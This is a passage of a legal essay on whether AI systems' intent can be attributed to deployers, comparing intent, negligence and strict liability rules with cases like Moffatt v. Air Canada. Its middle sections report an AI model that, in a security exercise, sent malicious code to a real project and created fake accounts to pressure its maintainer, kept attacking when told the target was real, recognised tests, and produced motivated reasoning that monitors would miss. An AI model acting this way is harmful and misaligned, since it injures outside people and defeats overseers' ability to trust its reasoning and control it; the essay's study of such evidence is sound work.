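If the rival's price were certain to stay high, the agent would do better by undercutting it. The agent therefore keeps its own price up to keep the rival's up, so the rival's high price is an intended result. A guaranteed rise in taxi fares would not change what the agent does, so the higher fares are a side effect, even if the agent predicted them. Showing that the agent intended the rival's high price would still not prove the agreement that the rules on joint conduct require.

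Ward and colleagues built on an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which they say had two faults. It could classify outcomes as intended when the agent had no power to influence them, and it could miss outcomes that were the reason for the agent's choice. In one of their examples, an algorithm gets people to watch something. Under the earlier definition, it intends them to watch only when they fall asleep, because that is the best outcome its policy can produce.

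The test goes against the applicants in the lending example. The model refuses people from a certain postcode to avoid defaults. If someone guaranteed their loans, it would have no reason to refuse them, so avoiding defaults is the intended result. The gap between ethnic groups adds nothing to the model's score, and guaranteeing the gap would not change any decision. The gap is therefore a side effect, and the model acts "in spite of" it in the sense used in *Feeney*. Looking for intent in the system gives the same answer here as looking for it among the managers.

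Intent is easy to find in these examples because somebody wrote down the score the system was to maximise. When a system has learned its own goal, nobody knows exactly what it in effect maximises, so an investigator would have to change the facts it is given and see whether it behaves differently.

### Replaying an attack with different facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real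 software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In its reasoning, the model had described its targets as simulated. A person who sincerely believed that might have a defence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the belief made any difference. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could do no damage. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would be harmful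 or out of scope.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The mistaken belief does not explain the attack, because the model behaved the same way when the summary corrected that belief. The replays don't show that the model wanted to hurt the maintainer either. It was probably trying to finish its task, with any harm as a side effect. AISI could have tested this by giving the model the protected data and seeing whether it stopped, but it reported no such replay. The fake accounts are easier to classify because they were a means of getting the code accepted, so the model probably intended that result under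 Ward and colleagues' definition.

This distinction would matter in a hacking case, where intent to gain access is often sufficient. If a court could attribute an agent's intent to its deployer, it would have the element that seems to be missing from the case against OpenAI.

It is harder to say what the model knew. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs that included any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%. A person who gives the right answer when asked normally knew it all along, but a model's answer to a direct question may reveal little about what influenced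 it during a long task.

The gap is also a problem for law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents can be expected to follow the law because they can increasingly reason about the law. Mythos 5 could judge the attack correctly and still carry it out, so a developer would have to test an agent's conduct as well as its legal knowledge.

### When the system suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to mention in their reasoning that someone might be testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

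A firm that presented a clean set of replays in court would face the same doubt. A bad result can be ambiguous too. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside its instructions, but they are weaker evidence that it would attack someone it believed was real.

Sometimes people give the model a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which the company had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. In such a case, the operator's mistake may be better evidence of fault than anything the model wrote.

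### Written reasoning and internal activity

A court should be careful with an agent's written reasoning, even though it looks like the kind of diary that prosecutors rarely get from a human defendant. In one replay, Mythos 5 inferred that the software project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think a tendency to complete tasks probably drives it, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

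A jury might suspect bad faith if a human defendant's errors all happened to excuse what they were doing. But someone who read only the model's reasoning might take the same pattern in a model for an honest mistake. The researchers note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents for this reason.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had used one. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn against treating an absence of guilty "thoughts" as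 proof of innocence. An explicit plan to deceive is more useful evidence, particularly if the system then carries it out.

Evidence from inside a model could provide a check on its written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a difficult maths question after a user had suggested an answer. Its written steps looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggestion. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

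Changing a model's internal activity can give more convincing evidence of what influences its decisions than reading that activity. Karvonen and Marks found patterns of activity that tracked race and gender, and neutralised them while the models assessed job applicants. Racial and gender gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points. Because the decisions changed, the patterns had presumably been influencing them.

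That could help some claimants whom the formal test does not. Under American law, a recruiter who uses race to predict performance discriminates intentionally, whatever the motive. If a model did the same and a court attributed its conduct to the employer, a disparate treatment claim could succeed without proof that anyone wanted a racial disparity. The evidence would still be open to challenge, since a pattern that tracks race may also track region or class. O'Keefe and colleagues hope interpretability will eventually show that a model foresaw a harm and treated it as a reason to act, but neither experiment does.

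Access to the model's reasoning is a more immediate problem. AISI had Mythos 5's full reasoning and Anthropic's cooperation. A rejected job applicant would have neither, and an employer that licenses a model may see only a summary of its reasoning.

### From the system to the deployer

Suppose a court accepts that a system acted intentionally. It still needs a rule that makes the deployer answer for this.

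One candidate for attributing an AI system's intent to its deployer is *respondeat superior*, the American rule that employers are liable for torts their employees commit within the scope of their work. Gervais and Nay compare an agent's instructions to a job description. If a firm tells its agent to "negotiate the best available terms", a lie the agent tells while negotiating falls within the job. However, the rule normally requires an employee to have committed a tort, and software cannot commit one in its own right.

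The scope-of-work limit also fits software badly. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked colleagues' payroll data because of a grudge. An AI agent has no private life to give it such a motive. Almost anything it did on a task might therefore count as part of the job, which could make deployers liable for more than employers are.

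Agency law works well for contracts. American statutes on electronic transactions let an "electronic agent" bind the firm that uses it, even if no person reviews the deal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But these rules attribute to the firm what its software did or said, and they don't require the software to have had a mental state.

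Traditionally, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant similarly. On this view, an AI system has no intent that could be attributed to its deployer. *Mobley v. Workday* does not solve this problem, because the alleged agent there was a software company rather than a program.

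Rules on corporate knowledge seem more promising. Since 1909, American courts have been able to attribute an employee's intent to a company in criminal cases. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's. A court might similarly treat information held by a firm's AI systems, such as the merger tip in the trading experiments, as the firm's knowledge.

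Intentions are much harder to combine this way. Two employees can each know part of a fact without either of them planning to defraud anyone. In 2010 another appeals court refused to let the government combine employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. *Operational Agency* argues that even corporate criminal liability presupposes a culpable person whose intent the court can attribute to the company. There may be no such person when the goal is one that an AI system learned.

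These difficulties grow when several firms are involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a July statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce concluded that English private law can generally deal with AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. It did not settle how to treat agents that work independently through many steps, or how to attribute damage when several AI systems contributed to it.

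Jurors may also disagree about who should take on an AI system's share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors divided fault among the people involved and the AI system, and then among the people alone. In a scenario about a leaked manuscript, three participants first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. If the deployer took on the system's whole share, its own would rise to 55%. But a juror could move some of that 15% to the victim, who would then receive less compensation. A court that wanted the deployer to bear the system's share would need to instruct jurors to assign it that way.

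### Metaphors, opaque systems and hidden aims

The most basic objection is that AI systems have intent only in a metaphorical sense. Ayres and Balkin regard them as agents without intentions, and on that view a court that "finds" intent in one is making a policy choice. Gervais and Nay reply that the law already attributes intent to companies. That is only partly convincing, because the law usually derives a company's intent from the decisions of people who could have acted otherwise.

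Gervais and Nay accept the objection for criminal law. They would not ascribe a guilty mind to a system that nobody can meaningfully punish, and would instead prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also rejects criminal responsibility for AI agents, partly because it is hard to give them traceable identities, but it proposes intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. So even supporters of attribution do not offer a way to convict a firm of spoofing or hacking based on what its system intended.

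Critics could also say that the approach rewards opacity, because if courts rely on logs and written reasoning, a firm can protect itself by keeping neither. Gervais and Nay would count opacity in favour of attribution and let courts draw adverse inferences against a firm that cannot explain a system it controls. This is fair when a firm has deleted its logs, but nobody can fully explain most deep learning systems. If that were enough for an adverse inference, almost every deployer would face one, and the result would be close to strict liability.

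Replays address opacity better because they need only a working copy of the system and a record of what it was doing, and the law could require firms to keep both. They also partly answer *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), which argues that human and machine contributions are often too entangled to separate and that courts applying tort law should stop trying. AISI could not separate every influence on Mythos 5, but it did isolate the effect of telling the model that its target was real.

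Finally, attribution could make deployers responsible for aims they could not have detected. A shop that licenses a chatbot did not train it and may be unable to find out what it learned. Gervais and Nay answer that people who delegate decisions have always borne the risk of how their agents use their discretion. The deployer also chooses the task and benefits from the work, while the victim usually does neither. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to what each controlled.

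These are good reasons to make the shop pay for the harm, but they do not show that it intended anything. In tort, a finding of intent can also bring punitive damages and remove some defences. Liability insurance commonly excludes harm the policyholder intended, so victims could find it harder to collect compensation unless courts treated the deployer's responsibility as purely vicarious.

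## Would negligence or strict liability work better than either standard?

Courts could also consider how carefully people built, tested and used a system, instead of looking for intent. Ayres and Balkin, who teach at Yale Law School, want this to be the general rule for AI. They see an AI program as an agent that creates risks for other people but has no intentions. If liability depends on intent, a firm can reduce its liability by replacing an employee with a program, and they think the law should not allow that.

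Ayres and Balkin would adapt two methods that courts already use when someone's intentions are hidden or missing. A court can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did. It can also ignore intentions and apply an objective standard to the people behind the program. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from whoever designs, maintains or runs the program. Where humans already owe more than reasonable care, they would owe the same when software does the work. A financial adviser who owes clients the highest level of care, for example, would still owe it after handing their savings to an AI system.

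Some rules would then be stricter for a firm that used software than for one that used people. Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that intent requirements mainly protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online threats case must prove that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. The Court reasoned that people might otherwise avoid lawful speech because they were unsure what was legal or feared that a court would make a mistake, but a program does not have these fears.

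Under a negligence standard, a developer that had to pay for careless errors about politicians might make its chatbot refuse to discuss them, much as ChatGPT cut off answers that included Brian Hood's name. Ayres and Balkin argue that listeners' rights do not usually add to a speaker's protection, since a malicious libel is unlawful even if people want to read it. But their argument does not cover honest mistakes, which American law tolerates partly so that the public can learn more about powerful people. The actual malice rule is also a constitutional requirement, so a legislature could not replace it with negligence unless the courts agreed that the rule does not cover software.

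### What designers and users would have to do

For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for false accusations, and update the system as new problems appeared. They would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse poor design, whereas in *Walters v. OpenAI* the warnings helped the company win. If different firms trained the model, adapted it and offered it to the public, each firm's duty would depend on its role.

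People who publish a chatbot's answers would also have to take reasonable steps to check damaging claims, at least until such errors become rare. Someone who wrote a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, would count as acting with actual malice.

In copyright law, a company can infringe without intending to, but wilful infringement can raise the damages to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin propose a *safe harbour*, which would protect a company from liability if it takes certain precautions. The company might have to block outputs that copy long passages, reject prompts containing unlicensed works, and remove material when a copyright owner asks. A court would then assess these precautions instead of comparing each output with each original. This would be much more practical for a system that produces millions of outputs, but an author could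 lose sales to a company that took the precautions and receive nothing. Ayres and Balkin accept that governments may need other ways to reward human creators.

### How a negligence claim works

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family sues the agent's developer for negligence.

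The plaintiff must first establish that the developer had a *duty* to take reasonable care towards people like the patient. In the United States, a judge decides whether this duty exists. A jury then usually decides whether the developer *breached* it by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm was, and what precautions were available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand treated a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

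The family must also prove *causation*. If the patient would have died even with prompt surgery, the claim fails. Finally, the death must be close enough to the kind of harm that made the developer's conduct careless, a requirement American lawyers call *proximate cause*.

Judges and juries can consider whether harm was foreseeable when they decide duty, breach or proximate cause. American courts have disagreed about where foreseeability belongs since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. The dissent would have recognised a duty to everyone and treated the distance as a matter of proximate cause. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when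 deciding duty, but most states still do. Courts in some of those states examine the facts so closely when deciding duty that a judge can dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

### When people know the risk but not the failure

The hospital agent's developer might admit that scheduling systems make mistakes, but argue that nobody could have predicted this one. The family would answer that putting patients in the wrong order is the obvious danger of such a system. Both could be right, so the outcome may depend on how specifically the court describes the risk.

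Older cases show the same difficulty. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in and was severely burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid, reacted chemically and caused an eruption that burned a worker. The English Court of Appeal rejected his claim. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. It is hard to state a rule that explains both results.

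Learned behaviour makes such disputes more likely. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, distinguishes harms caused by flawed code from harms caused by the system's own judgement, which people influenced but did not design. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) discusses the argument that complex systems can cause harms that are not legally foreseeable, and proposes a compensation fund instead. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* calls this a "foreseeability gap". It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to keep records of where their data and components came from.

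Others see less need for change. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that courts created the existing rules to be flexible and can adapt them. MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, notes in *AI Tort Liability* that American courts have used negligence principles to deal with dangerous conduct for more than a century.

Abungu wants judges to treat an injury as foreseeable when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care, if the developer's autonomous agent caused the injury through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The plaintiff would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular error. A jury would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

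Abungu argues that developers should not be able to use unpredictability as a defence, because they choose to build systems that are hard to predict and benefit from doing so. They could use simpler models, such as decision trees, but prefer neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to give agents independence. Abungu rejects the reply that every leading company builds AI this way, because courts have often held that an industry's usual practice was careless.

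The argument is a convincing reason not to excuse developers automatically, but it is weaker as proof of carelessness. A decision tree cannot write software or hold a conversation, so for many products the only realistic alternative to using an unpredictable model is not to offer the product.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that removing foreseeability from duty would require people to prevent what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that the jury would still consider foreseeability later. But a claim can also fail at the proximate cause stage if the injury happened through an unexpected chain of events, and a developer could describe most failures that arise from a system's learned behavior that way. The reform would get more cases to a jury but would not define how specific a foreseeable risk must be.

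A better test might be whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm even if nobody had predicted the exact failure. For example, the hospital agent's developer could have required a nurse to approve any delay for a critical patient. That would protect patients whether the error came from bad data, a misunderstood instruction or an unknown cause. The novelty of the failure is a poor excuse if an inexpensive general safeguard would have prevented the harm. But the developer was probably not negligent if the only effective safeguard required knowing about an undiscovered weakness.

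Publicized incidents also change what people should foresee. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company would struggle to argue that it never imagined an agent escaping from a test. California contends in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was already foreseeable when it happened.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury. Negligence law gives much less protection against purely financial losses, so a borrower who was refused a loan or a driver who was overcharged would often have no claim. Misleading statements to customers are an exception, as a small Canadian case shows.

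In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct rule.

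The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal seems to have added up the two fares incorrectly, leaving Moffatt C$10 short.)

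The tribunal's decision against Air Canada contains little about what the airline did wrong. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not discuss what testing would have caught the error. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for its website whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot". This is close to strict liability, although the tribunal applied a negligence test. The decision does not bind other courts, and a company with good testing records might do better in a larger case.

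### What California's AB 316 bars

Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions helped to inspire the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). The law bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still raise any other affirmative defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

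In the hospital case, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent made its own decision. The developer could still argue that the hospital had ignored its instructions, that the patient would have died anyway, or that no reasonable developer would have expected the error. The last argument is close to the forbidden one, so defendants will probably try to present the forbidden argument as a claim that the error was unforeseeable.

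Legislators considered going further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a May analysis, quotes an earlier view that the bill aimed to stop defendants from arguing that AI had acted unforeseeably. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that this risked creating strict liability. In September the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences would remain available, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). That analysis also found no example of a defendant winning with the banned argument, so the law may change the outcome of few cases.

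AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that it applies even to a firm with little insight into the AI tool it bought. Such a firm may therefore want its supplier to promise compensation if the tool causes harm.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU will soon apply a rule that is closer to strict liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed "after 9 December", which left those launched on that day outside both the old rules and the new. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to 8 December.

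Software now expressly counts as a product, even if customers do not pay for it, but the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release.

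The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

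Foreseeability still matters in a narrower form, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own ignorance is not enough. The relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, including through updates. If, six months after launch, researchers find a way to detect a dangerous tendency in a model, a developer that still controls the model can no longer rely on the tendency having been undetectable at launch. EU countries can also remove the defence for certain types of product.

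Most deployers fall outside the directive because it applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and distributors. The hospital would not be liable just for using a scheduling agent, but it could count as the manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified it. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to non-professional property or loss of non-professional data. Neither Hugging Face nor a borrower who was refused a loan could therefore claim under the directive.

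A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these other cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Claimants who aren't covered by the Product Liability Directive must rely on national law without these rules.

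### One deployment under three rules

A simple example shows how each rule affects a company's decisions. Suppose a company could earn $70,000 by using an AI agent to run warehouse machinery. Nobody wants an accident, but without monitoring there is a 5% chance of one that would cost other people $2 million, so the expected loss is $100,000. Monitoring costs $40,000 and reduces the chance to 2%, which lowers the expected loss to $40,000.

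| | No deployment | Deployment without monitoring | Deployment with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss to others | $0 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| **Net result for society** | **$0** | **−$30,000** | **−$10,000** |
| Company's expected profit under an intent rule | $0 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Company's expected profit under negligence | $0 | −$30,000 | $30,000 |
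| Company's expected profit under strict liability | $0 | −$30,000 | −$10,000 |

Under an intent rule, the company never pays for an accident, so it makes the most money by deploying without monitoring, which is the worst result for society.

Under negligence, monitoring is a reasonable precaution because it costs $40,000 and prevents $60,000 of expected harm. The company would have to pay for an accident only if it had not monitored. It therefore deploys with monitoring and expects to earn $30,000. Victims still bear an expected loss of $40,000, so society loses $10,000 overall.

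Under strict liability, the company pays for any accident, however careful it was. It would lose money with or without taking care, so it does not deploy, which is the best result for society. Negligence produces a worse result because courts usually consider how carefully a company carried out an activity, not whether the activity was worthwhile. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out this difference in 1980.

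Different assumptions can reverse the ranking. Suppose customers would gain $25,000 more from the agent than they pay for it. Deployment with monitoring would then benefit society by $15,000, but under strict liability the company would still expect to lose $10,000 and would not deploy. Negligence would produce the best result in this case. The problem is serious for technologies whose developers capture only a small share of the benefits.

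Strict liability also works badly if the company cannot pay the full damages. If it has only $1 million to lose, its expected liability without monitoring falls to 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. It can expect a profit of $20,000 without monitoring and $10,000 with it, so it would deploy without monitoring. Under negligence it would still monitor, because a careful company pays no damages and keeps $30,000. With only $500,000 to lose, it would skip monitoring under either rule. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less for monitored systems. The EU directive also lets member states use compensation schemes where a liable company is insolvent.

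Mistakes by courts can also change what the company does under negligence. If victims could prove a failure to monitor in only 30% of cases, the company's expected liability for skipping it would be $30,000. It would earn $40,000 without monitoring and $30,000 with it, so it would skip monitoring, as it would under an intent rule. This could easily happen with opaque systems, whose failures are hard to trace. If courts instead wrongly blamed a careful company after more than three-quarters of accidents, it would not deploy at all. Strict liability avoids disputes about care, but victims must still prove that the system caused their loss.

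### How liability affects testing

The company in this example knows the chance of an accident, but a real company may have to test its system to find out. Whether it runs those tests depends partly on how a court would use the results.

When liability depends on knowledge, a deployer can benefit from ignorance, so the lender from the earlier example has a reason not to calculate its approval rates. Effects standards remove that advantage and give the lender a reason to reduce the disparity. But the lender still has a reason not to record test results, because they could establish the disparity that its opponents have to prove.

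Negligence gives firms a more direct reason to test, because failing to test can itself be careless. Ayres and Balkin include thorough testing among a designer's duties. Legislative staff similarly argue in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that potential liability encourages companies to invest in testing and monitoring. Baker Botts advises firms to keep test results and monitoring logs as proof that they took care. These records help only if the firm responds to what it finds. A company that discovers a dangerous fault and releases the product anyway will usually be in a worse position than one whose reasonable tests missed it. Firms may therefore prefer tests that are just thorough enough to count as reasonable.

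Under strict liability, a firm owes the same compensation for an accident whether or not it tested the system, so it has less reason to fear the test results, and it avoids paying compensation for any accident it prevents. A record of ignored warnings could still lead to punitive damages.

### Privileges and safe harbours

One remedy is a *privilege*, which keeps certain test results out of court. Since 1996, US fair lending law has protected some tests that lenders run on their own compliance, if they correct any likely violations. But the rules limit the privilege to tests that generate new information, such as sending people to pose as applicants. An analysis of existing loan files does not qualify, so the privilege probably would not cover the lender's approval rates.

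Extending the privilege to audits of models would encourage more testing, but a broad privilege could leave claimants without the data they need, a problem that the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* already face. A better version would protect the firm's written analysis but not the underlying data, and would end if the firm failed to fix what it found. American courts already apply a similar idea to repairs made after an accident, which plaintiffs generally cannot use as proof of negligence because allowing it might discourage repairs.

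Safe harbours reduce liability itself. In 2023, US senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed one for securities violations involving AI. Ayres and Balkin explain that the bill would have removed the need to prove intent but excused anyone who "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. A firm could have been liable for a trading system that learned to break the rules, even if nobody had planned it, but careful testing would have been a defence. Congress did not pass the bill.

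Under California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, courts would have presumed that a developer was not liable if a private body chosen by the state had certified its AI system, although a victim could have rebutted that presumption. Certification would give developers more certainty than a jury's view of reasonable care. But if developers could choose among certifiers and paid their fees, certifiers might compete by being lenient. A certificate can also become outdated when a model changes or someone discovers a new failure.

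The conditions of a safe harbour matter more than its existence. The Texas defence gives firms little reason to look for unintended harm, and New York City's Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on their audits. A useful safe harbour would require the lender to measure its approval rates, look for a less discriminatory model, adopt it if it predicted default equally well, and repeat these steps whenever the model changed. In return, the lender might avoid penalties and punitive damages, but applicants could still claim compensation for any legally recognised loss.
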